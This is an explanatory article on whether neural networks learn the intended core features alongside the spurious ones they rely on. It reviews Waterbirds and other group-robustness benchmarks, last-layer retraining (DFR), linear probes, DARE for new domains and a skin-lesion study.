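# Whether neural networks learn the intended features alongside the spurious ones they rely on

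## What it means to learn a feature and what it means to use it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on what the label means. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that a neural network has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In the pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can do well on them by using the bird, the background or both, and its average accuracy gives little indication of which. A network that relies mostly on the background may never have learned to recognise the birds, or it may have learned to but given that knowledge too little weight. Since 2022 researchers have worked out ways to tell these cases apart, which matters because they take very different amounts of effort to fix.

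### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the correlation in Waterbirds by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The dataset labels seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The bird is the core feature, the property that the label is meant to depend on. The background is the spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the correlation breaks. Which feature is core and which is spurious depends on the task. When Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to name the background instead,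 the bird became the spurious feature, and the networks relied on it.

A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The table shows each group's size in the training set and the share of new pictures from it that a network got wrong after ordinary training. The error rates come from the slides of a talk by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) on the same work.

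| Group | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 21% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 40% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 5% |

Papers differ on which group has which size. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four numbers but list the groups in a different order, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the 56 images are waterbirds on land, and the dataset table in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) gives each group the same size as above.

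Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which break the correlation between bird and background. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that identified the background perfectly and ignored the bird would get 95% of the training set right but every minority image wrong. The network in the table classifies 60% of the waterbirds on land correctly, so its output depends partly on the bird. It misclassifies waterbirds on land about twice as often as landbirds on water. This may be because land is the stronger misleading cue, since in training a land background means a landbird 98% of the time, while a water background means a waterbird only 85% of the time.

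Average accuracy barely reflects this. The four error rates average about 3% when weighted by each group's share of the training set, and Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% average accuracy for this kind of training. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups, is 60.0%. The gap can be much larger. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

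Sagawa and colleagues had to build the test set differently from the training set to measure the minority groups at all. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, which gives 642 waterbirds on land. When they report an average, they weight the group results back to training proportions. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of the bird labels are wrong, but they follow the usual practice of leaving them uncorrected. Because of these errors, small differences between methods near the top of the scale deserve some suspicion.

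### Three more benchmarks

Waterbirds is small and synthetic, so most studies add three larger datasets in which nobody planted the correlation.

The task in CelebA is to predict whether the celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The spurious feature is gender, because 94% of the blond people in the dataset are women. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

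The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence, which is disproportionately common in contradictions. This correlation is a by-product of having crowdworkers write the sentences. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

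The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion, race or gender. Kirichenko and colleagues found 92.1% average accuracy and 55.6% on the worst group. Papers form the groups for this dataset in two ways. One treats eight identities separately, which yields sixteen overlapping groups, and the other considers only whether a comment mentions any of them, which yields four. Worst-group figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

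### What training minimizes

The ordinary training behind all these figures is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Write ℓ for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. ERM looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

In that average the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. The best-known alternative is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which computes the average loss separately within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

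max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the n_g examples in group g

Training focuses on whichever group the model currently performs worst on, however few examples that group has. The drawback is that someone must label every training example with its group.

In the standard setting, ERM fits the minority training examples but does poorly on new ones. Large networks can fit their training data completely, and those that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. Group DRO had the same difficulty, since a network with almost no loss on any training example also has almost no loss on the worst group. On CelebA, both methods ended at 41.1% worst-group test accuracy. Their results diverged only when the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting all the training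 data. Group DRO then rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%.

Those numbers measure the whole network's output, so they don't show what group DRO changed inside it. Finding that out requires examining the network's parts separately.

### The extractor and the last layer

Most classifiers of this kind have a natural seam near the end. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, write the network as a composition of two functions, so that the output for an input x is

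h(e(x))

The feature extractor e is every layer except the last. It turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation. The last layer h is a linear map. For each class, it multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In ResNet-50, the image network that most of these studies use, the representation has 2,048 entries. A last layer for two classes has about four thousand adjustable numbers, while the extractor has more than twenty million. Researchers usually start with a network that is already trained, either a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or, for text, a language network called BERT, and continue training it on the benchmark.

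A toy example shows how a network can learn the intended feature and still make wrong predictions. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, b and g, where b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The last layer computes 1·b + 2·g and predicts "waterbird" when the result is positive. A waterbird on water scores 3 and is classified correctly, but a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is classified as a landbird. Landbirds on water are likewise misclassified as waterbirds, so worst-group accuracy is zero, although b is correct for every picture. Changing the weight on g from 2 to 0 makes every prediction correct.

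If the extractor instead produces g twice and b not at all, worst-group accuracy is again zero, and the outputs match the first network's on every picture. But this time no choice of weights helps, because nothing in the representation distinguishes a waterbird on land from a landbird on land.

The additive description is a fair approximation on Waterbirds, even though real representations do not have one entry that encodes only the bird and another that encodes only the background. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network three versions of each test image: the full image, the bird alone, and the background alone. The class scores for the full image were close to the sum of the scores for its two parts. This would also explain why the network in the table classifies only some waterbirds on land correctly, if the evidence from the bird is sometimes strong enough to outweigh the evidence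 from the forest behind it.

### Learned, used, or neither

A network has learned the core feature only if its representations contain the feature in a form its last layer could use. The mere presence of the information isn't enough, since the pixels of the photograph also contain the bird. Because the last layer can only take weighted sums, researchers usually test for learning by freezing the extractor, fitting a new linear classifier to its representations, and measuring how well that classifier predicts the property. Such a classifier is called a linear probe, and a property that a probe can recover is called decodable. Izmailov and colleagues measure the quality of a representation by how accurately the core feature can be decoded from it, and they sometimes fit a second probe to the spurious feature for comparison. Decodability comes in degrees, and it doesn't depend on whether the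 network's own last layer uses the property.

Researchers fit the probe on examples in which background and bird type are unrelated, and score it by its accuracy on the combination of the two where it does worst. A probe fitted and scored on pictures with the original 95% correlation could reach about 95% accuracy from the background alone, so its accuracy would be no evidence that the network had learned features of the birds.

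In a failure of feature learning, the network errs because its representation lacks a good version of the core feature, so every linear classifier on top of it will do badly on some group. In a failure of feature use, the representation contains the core feature and a good linear classifier exists, but the network's own last layer gives the feature too little weight. This second fault has drawn interest beyond image classification because it somewhat resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a system acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

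If a network has learned the core feature but does not use it, refitting the few thousand weights of the last layer is enough. This takes minutes on one processor and perhaps a few hundred well-chosen examples. If the network has not learned the feature, the extractor itself has to change, through different training data, a different starting network or a training method that acts on all the layers. Retraining all twenty million parameters wastes effort when only the last layer is at fault, and refitting the last layer achieves nothing when the representation lacks the core feature. Many networks will have some of each fault, representing the core feature imprecisely and also giving it too little weight.

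### The diagnosis before 2022

Until 2022 most researchers blamed the representation when deep networks failed on unfamiliar data. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, say a common explanation was that the networks do not recover the "correct" features. They observe that many proposed remedies assumed this, since they changed the training objective for the whole network. The usual measure, accuracy on a test set, could not have shown the assumption to be wrong, because it evaluates the extractor and the last layer together. Shah and colleagues had also provided evidence for the assumption in 2020, when they showed that networks trained on synthetic images can rely entirely on a simple feature and ignore a more complex one that predicts the label equally well.

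Some earlier work bore on which of the two parts was at fault, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly is a little too strong. Kirichenko and colleagues cite two studies from 2020. In one, Menon and colleagues retrained the classifier to correct errors on subgroups. The other found that information about shape could still be partly decoded from networks biased toward texture. But these results were scattered, and the main effort went into training better extractors.

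Experiments in 2022 suggested that the problem lay in the last layer, because refitting that layer alone, on data with every group equally represented, recovered most of the lost accuracy on the standard benchmarks. As Hill and colleagues stress, this repair assumes that ERM has learned both features, which theory does not guarantee. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls that condition "highly nontrivial". It analyses a small network on a task where the label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on, but a simpler spurious feature also predicts the label. The paper proves that when the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be, the spurious feature inevitably dominates what the network learns.

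## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

The experiments that led researchers to suspect the last layer rather than the extractor relied mainly on Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in April 2022. They proposed it as a way to fix models, but it also tests what the extractor has learned, since a new last layer can only help if the frozen extractor already supplies the information it needs. Later studies have mostly accepted the results but disagreed about what explains them, so the details of the procedure matter.

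### The procedure

DFR starts from an ordinary trained network. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, initialized with ImageNet weights, using ERM for 100 passes through the training set. At this stage they used no group labels and did not compensate for the rarity of the minority groups. They then discarded the last layer and froze everything before it.

The new last layer learns from examples held out from the extractor's training. On the benchmarks, these came from the validation set, which is normally reserved for choosing settings such as the learning rate. The researchers compute the representation of each held-out picture and rescale every entry to have mean zero and standard deviation one across the held-out data. After that, they use only the representations.

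The balanced subset contains every example from the smallest group and an equal number drawn at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, 133 waterbirds on water, 466 landbirds on water and 467 landbirds on land, so a balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, with 182 validation images, so a balanced subset has 728.

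What remains is logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier. Write zᵢ for the representation of picture i and yᵢ for its label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The method finds the weights w and the offset b that minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first sum is small when each score w·zᵢ + b is far from zero and has the same sign as its label. The second is an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with each weight's absolute value, so a weight that barely improves the fit ends up at exactly zero. With 2,048 weights and only 532 pictures, many classifiers would fit the balanced subset perfectly, including some that rely on coincidences in those pictures. The penalty favours classifiers that use few entries of the representation. To choose its strength λ, the researchers fit the classifier on half of the validation set with each of seven values and keep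 the value that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. Then they refit on the whole validation set.

A single balanced subset leaves out most of the majority examples, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the regression on ten random balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights. Averaging the weights works because the classifiers are linear, so the averaged weights give each picture the average of its ten scores. On Waterbirds, ten draws of 133 use almost all of the landbirds at least once, but no regression trains on more landbirds than waterbirds.

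Both refinements improved worst-group accuracy. Without the ℓ1 penalty, retraining reached 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for the full procedure. On CelebA, a single regression reached about 85%, while the average of three reached 88.6%.

Retraining the last layer works better on data that the feature extractor was not trained on. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar had retrained the last layer on the training set itself. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew their balanced subsets from the training data instead of fresh data, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. They attribute the drop to the extractor having already fitted the minority examples in the training set, so that it represents them differently from new examples of the same group. A last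 layer retrained on those examples is then tested on a different distribution. When they plotted the Waterbirds representations in two dimensions, the minority groups shifted between training and test images but not between validation and test images.

### Waterbirds without the backgrounds

Before retraining anything, Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether a network that does badly on the minority groups can recognise the birds at all. They built three versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. For the 100% version, they deleted the minority images. They trained a network on each version and tested it on normal pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. They also trained a fourth network on only the grey-background pictures.

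| Training pictures | Worst group, normal pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The correlation between bird and background greatly affects accuracy on normal pictures but has almost no effect when the background is grey. The third network's training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. That network does worse than guessing when the background conflicts with the bird, yet it classifies birds on grey almost as well as the other networks do. This fits the additive account of the class scores. In the toy network that computes 1·b + 2·g, a grey background amounts to setting g to zero, so the answer depends only on the bird.

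The reverse task, naming the background, gave similar results. At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds, so the networks were not specifically biased toward using backgrounds over birds.

The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey pictures, so it cannot have learned any link between birds and backgrounds. It still gets a quarter of its worst group wrong on normal pictures, about as many as the network trained at 95%, presumably because it has never seen scenery. So a low worst-group score in the first column is not enough to show that a network relies on a spurious correlation, although a score of 38.4% on a two-way choice is hard to explain otherwise.

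The grey test also has a weakness, because it still uses the network's old last layer, which a blank background might bias toward one class. This can't have happened much on Waterbirds, since accuracy was about 94% or better for both kinds of bird. A larger worry is that all these networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied much of what they needed to recognise birds.

### Dominoes

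For a harder test, without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used images that resemble dominoes, with one small picture stacked on another. The design goes back to Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In the 2022 version the top half is always a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and a network can tell those apart almost at once. The bottom half determines the label, and it comes in three levels of difficulty:

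- a handwritten 7 or 9, also from MNIST
- a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing
- a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs

The top digit is the spurious feature and the lower picture is the core feature. In the training data, the digit matched the label 100%, 99% or 95% of the time, and the lower picture always matched it. The researchers trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights for 500 passes over the data, then tested it on images in which the two halves matched half the time.

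Blacking out the top half of the image, the counterpart of the grey background, was a poor test here. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may classify an empty top half as a 1 without using the lower picture. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe to the frozen representations, using a balanced set of images held out of training. The worst-group accuracies below come from a chart in the first version of their paper. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained and tested with the top half blacked out, which serves as a ceiling.

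| Lower picture | Match in training | Network's own output | Linear probe | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 7 or 9 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 7 or 9 | 95% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Coat or dress | 100% | 0% | 90% | 97% |
| Coat or dress | 99% | 72% | 94% | 97% |
| Coat or dress | 95% | 83% | 95% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 100% | 0% | 62% | 90% |
| Car or truck | 99% | 0% | 81% | 90% |
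| Car or truck | 95% | 82% | 90% | 90% |

When the correlation is 100%, all three networks rely entirely on the top digit and get every image in the worst group wrong. A probe can still decode the lower picture when it is a digit or a piece of clothing, but for cars and trucks it reaches only 62%, where chance is 50%. When at least 1% of the training images break the correlation, the probe does well on all three pairings, although at 99% correlation it is still nine points below the ceiling for cars and trucks.

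In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted the same kind of probe on images with both halves. These networks had never seen a lower picture in training, but the probes still reached 92.5% for 7 or 9, 92.1% for coat or dress, and 61.4% for car or truck. An extractor that can tell a 0 from a 1 presumably responds to strokes and outlines, and outlines are most of what separates a coat from a dress. So in the 100% rows, the scores of 90% for clothing and 62% for vehicles are no evidence that the networks learned anything about clothing or vehicles from their training. Only the digit pairing clearly beats the control, at 99% against 92.5%.

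The car-or-truck network trained at 99% is instead the strongest evidence that a network can learn features without using them. It misclassifies the entire worst group, while a probe on its representations gets 81% right, about twenty points more than the control. Most of the gap must therefore come from what the network learned about the photographs, which its last layer made no effective use of.

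Results were similar on coloured digits, where the task was to sort ten digits into five classes, each usually paired with its own colour. When the colour matched the class 99.5% of the time, a small network scored 0% on its worst group, and DFR raised that to 80.4%. When the colour matched 95% of the time, DFR raised the score from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without any link between colour and class. Even when the colour always matched, DFR reached 77.3%, but the Dominoes control suggests that some of that score may not come from training on the digits' shapes.

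### Results on the four benchmarks

DFR raised worst-group accuracy on every standard benchmark, by 9 to 41 percentage points. The table compares DFR with the ERM networks it started from and with group DRO. The averages use Sagawa and colleagues' weighting.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
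| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR matches or slightly beats group DRO on three of the four datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. It also needs fewer group labels, since it requires them only for the validation set. However, DFR fits weights to the validation set, while group DRO uses it only to choose settings. Spread Spurious Attribute is a fairer comparison in that respect, because it uses the labelled validation examples to guess the groups of the training examples. It scored 89.0%, 89.8%, 76.6% and 69.9% on the four datasets, outperforming DFR on two of them and trailing it on the others.

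Kirichenko and colleagues did not run group DRO themselves but took its scores from other papers, which report different results. The first version of their paper included a second set of scores, from a study that found 87.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA. The published table omits these and keeps only the higher figures. If anything, this makes DFR look slightly weaker by comparison, but the disagreement between sources means that differences of two or three points between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

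The improvement came with a drop in average accuracy of about four points on both image datasets and five on CivilComments. Some loss is unavoidable because, when 95% of the pictures follow the correlation, the background is useful evidence, and a classifier that stops using it will misclassify some ordinary pictures it used to get right.

DFR helps the image networks much more than the language networks. It removed roughly three quarters of the worst-group errors on Waterbirds and CelebA, but only about a quarter on MultiNLI and a third on CivilComments. The benchmark scores alone can't establish whether the remaining errors on text come from representations that lack a good version of the core feature or from the difficulty of the tasks. Difficulty is a possible cause because average accuracy on MultiNLI is only about 82%, and group DRO, which changes every layer, does little better than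 DFR on either text dataset.

### How far the extractor depends on minority examples

The ERM score for Waterbirds in the table, 74.9%, is well above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training depends heavily on the training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues got scores from 24.1% to 76.5% across eight combinations of learning rate, batch size, image augmentation and penalty on large weights. After DFR, all eight networks scored between 88.0% and 93.1%, and the one that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%. The networks therefore had representations of nearly the same quality despite behaving very differently on the minority groups, as one would expect if the settings mainly affected how the last layer weighs the features.

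In a further experiment, the researchers removed the minority groups from the data used to train the feature extractor with ERM, then fitted a new last layer on a balanced subset of the training set that included those groups. For Waterbirds, this subset can contain at most 224 images, 56 from each of four groups. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. In CivilComments, removing the minority groups left only toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless ones that don't, so a network could classify every remaining comment by whether it mentions an identity. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 8.4% to 66.5%.

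These results strongly support the claim that ERM still learns the core feature. On CelebA, the 89.0% exceeds the 80.7% from an extractor that had trained on the minority examples, because the last layer in this experiment learned from examples the extractor had not seen.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried refitting more of the network on the balanced validation data. Restarting the last two layers from random weights gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, and restarting the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%. Restarting every layer gave 35.6% and 77.8%, as expected with so few pictures. A better comparison is a complete ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights and trained only on the balanced validation pictures, which reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, this network came within four points of DFR without ever training on the biased set, so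 it is unclear how much of the bird information in DFR's extractor came from ERM on the biased data and how much came from pretraining.

### The conclusion and the limits the researchers set on it

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem with spurious correlations lies in how a network weights its features, not in the features themselves. If they are right, all that remains is to find a linear combination of the network's existing features that doesn't depend on the spurious correlation.

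They qualified it by accepting that ERM's representations leave room for improvement, and that one can construct datasets on which networks suppress a predictive feature. On Dominoes, they claimed good decodability only if the correlation is below 100% or the core feature is not too much harder than the spurious one, and cars and trucks at 100% meet neither condition. They also reported that pretraining had a dramatic effect on Waterbirds. In their ImageNet experiments, retraining the last layer made a network rely less on texture, but training a whole network on images without the usual textures reduced that reliance much more.

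DFR also needs someone to know what the spurious feature is and to label a balanced set of examples by it. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that practically every competing method uses group labels at least to choose its settings, and that anyone who has such labels should use them to fit the model too. That is a reasonable defence of DFR as a method, but the labels raise a different problem for the diagnosis. The new last layer was trained on examples that were both held out and balanced, so either difference from the old layer could explain the improvement. Hill and colleagues later traced the success of last-layer retraining primarily to the balance.

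Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, so the final representation may not contain everything the network has learned. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from every layer and got significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. If the earlier layers hold useful information that the final representation has lost, then part of the problem on those benchmarks is in the extractor after all, and reweighting the last layer's inputs cannot fix it.

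## Whether the result holds on ImageNet, new domains and medical images

Each of the four standard benchmarks has one known spurious feature and enough labelled examples to balance it. Ordinary data is messier. ImageNet's thousand classes appear with many backgrounds and textures, moving from photographs to sketches changes many features at once, and a hospital archive may contain almost no examples of the minority group. Last-layer retraining has had mixed success in these settings, and how much it helps is a clue to whether the fault lies in the learned features or in the last layer.

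### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Backgrounds correlate with classes in ImageNet because people photograph butterflies on flowers and tench in the hands of anglers. To measure the effect of this correlation, Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images. Its altered copies include Mixed-Rand, which places each object on a background taken at random from another picture, and a foreground-only version, which makes the background black.

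The extractor was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then frozen. Its own last layer was built for a different set of classes, so the researchers fitted a new one for the baseline on the unaltered training images. This comparison is cleaner than the one on Waterbirds because the baseline and the repaired network both have a refitted last layer and differ only in the images used to fit it.

The baseline scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on Mixed-Rand, so a random background lowered accuracy by about six points compared with no background. Fitting the last layer on Mixed-Rand pictures instead improved accuracy on both sets. It also helped with objects pasted onto paintings, a background found in neither training set. Fitting the layer on equal numbers of mixed and unaltered pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs only slightly. Accuracy improved little on ImageNet-R, a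 collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, which differ from photographs in much more than their backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also gave each test object seven different backgrounds and checked whether the prediction changed. It stayed the same 87.5% of the time for the baseline and 92.4% after retraining on mixed pictures. They also measured how often the prediction for a Mixed-Rand picture matched the class its background came from, which fell from 14.8% to 11.2% after retraining. They describe this as counting only predictions that match the background and not the object, but 14.8% is more than the baseline's total error rate on those pictures, so the count probably includes cases where the object and the random background come from the same class. With nine classes, a network that ignored backgrounds would still match them about 11.1% of the time, so on this reading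 the retrained layer had almost stopped following the background.

### Texture and shape

Retraining did much less for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had shown in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people classify by shape. Their test pictures combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of these pictures that it classifies by shape. They also made Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, so that the original textures no longer indicate the class.

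Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet and retrained its last layer on stylized images, either alone or combined with ordinary ones. The table compares these networks with ones that Geirhos and colleagues trained in full on the same data.

| Data | Layers trained on it | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 21.4% | 76.0% |
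| Stylized | Last only | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Stylized | All | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | Last only | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Both | All | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Training the full network on stylized images alone raises shape bias by 60 points, while retraining only the last layer on them raises it by less than 13. The smaller gain is more likely due to the extractor than to a shortage of data, since the new layer was fitted to 1.2 million images in which texture was useless. The extractor may represent shape poorly, or so mixed with texture that a linear map can't separate them. This is therefore mostly a failure of feature learning.

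When the training data includes both kinds of image, training only the last layer achieves most of what full training does, but full training doesn't achieve much. Texture still predicts the class in half of the pictures, and even a network trained from scratch on this mixture still uses it. More shape bias isn't always better. The network with 81.4% shape bias performs worst of the five on ordinary photographs.

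Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless argue that the last layer has a large influence on shape bias. They point to a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. Its shape bias was only 20.5%, yet it did better than a standard network when transferred to segmentation (outlining objects), which suggests that it had better shape features. But the fine-tuning may have changed the earlier layers too, and the gap between 34.0% and 81.4% is more direct evidence.

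### New domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues asked the same question about domain generalization, in which a network trains on several kinds of data and then has to work on a kind it has never seen. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A network might train on the first three and be tested on sketches. Researchers don't have to identify a spurious feature in this setting, and there may be no single one.

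They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains and froze it. They then fitted a new last layer on labelled examples from all the domains, including the test domain, and scored it on other examples from the test domain. They call this "cheating", since a real system would have no labels from the new domain. For comparison, they also trained the whole network on all the domains.

The cheating last layer beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the fully cheating network and sometimes did better, though on a few domains it was about five points behind. So even when the extractor had not been trained on any sketches, a linear classifier using its representations could classify sketches nearly as well as if the whole network had been trained on them.

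Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran the experiment on the pretrained network before any fine-tuning, to check whether a linear classifier with 2,048 inputs could succeed on almost any features. The cheating layer did not reliably do well on that network's features, so its success depended on what ERM had learned from the training domains. When they shrank the representation, accuracy generally fell, but the pattern persisted.

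They concluded that the current bottleneck is "robust regression", by which they mean using only the training domains to choose a linear predictor that will also work elsewhere. This account fits the results of older methods such as Group DRO and invariant risk minimization, which looks for predictors that hold across all training domains. Both had done 5 to 10 points worse than ERM on parts of the DomainNet dataset when applied to whole networks, but they did better than ERM on most of those domains when applied only to a last layer on frozen features.

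Their own method, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), assumes that each domain distorts a shared representation in its own way, and tries to undo the distortion before fitting anything. Write z for a picture's representation, and μₑ and Σₑ for the mean and covariance of the representations in domain e. The ideal adjustment would be

Σₑ^(−1/2) · (z − μₑ)

After this step, called whitening, every domain has mean zero and the same spread in every direction. If sketches vary widely along a direction where photographs barely vary, whitening puts both on the same scale. A single classifier can then serve all the domains.

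The difficulty is that μₑ and Σₑ are unknown for a domain that has not arrived yet. DARE deals with the mean by a constraint. Its classifier β must give all k classes the same probability at the mean of every training domain, so that a domain's mean has no effect on the prediction and there is no need to subtract it. With ℓ as the loss, and softmax as the function that turns scores into probabilities, the method solves

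minimize over β: Σ over training domains e of the average of ℓ(βᵀ Σₑ^(−1/2) z, y)

subject to softmax(βᵀ Σₑ^(−1/2) μₑ) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every e

Because the new domain's covariance is unknown, DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. The relative squared error of this estimate was below 10% for eleven of the twelve held-out domains that Rosenfeld and colleagues checked, but 22% for the sketches in PACS. They also prove that no linear predictor has a better worst case than DARE's if the new domain differs from the training domains mainly in directions along which those domains' means already vary.

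Whitening makes the best classifiers for different domains more similar. On VLCS, a dataset that combines four photograph collections, the researchers fitted the best classifier for each domain separately and measured how closely their directions matched. Whitening raised the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72.

DARE's gains in accuracy were modest. Compared with an ordinary last layer on the same features, it added about three points on each domain of Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects. On DomainNet's clip art, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 61.7%, but just giving large domains less weight raised it to 61.0%. On one domain of VLCS, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.5%. DARE therefore missed most of the 10 to 15 points that the cheating layer gained. The experiment is good evidence that a suitable last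 layer exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find that layer without labels from the new domain.

### Skin lesions

Reliance on a spurious feature could do real harm in medical imaging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, which a network had to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. They then refitted the last layer of an ERM-trained ResNet-50 on a balanced validation set of 240 images.

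| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

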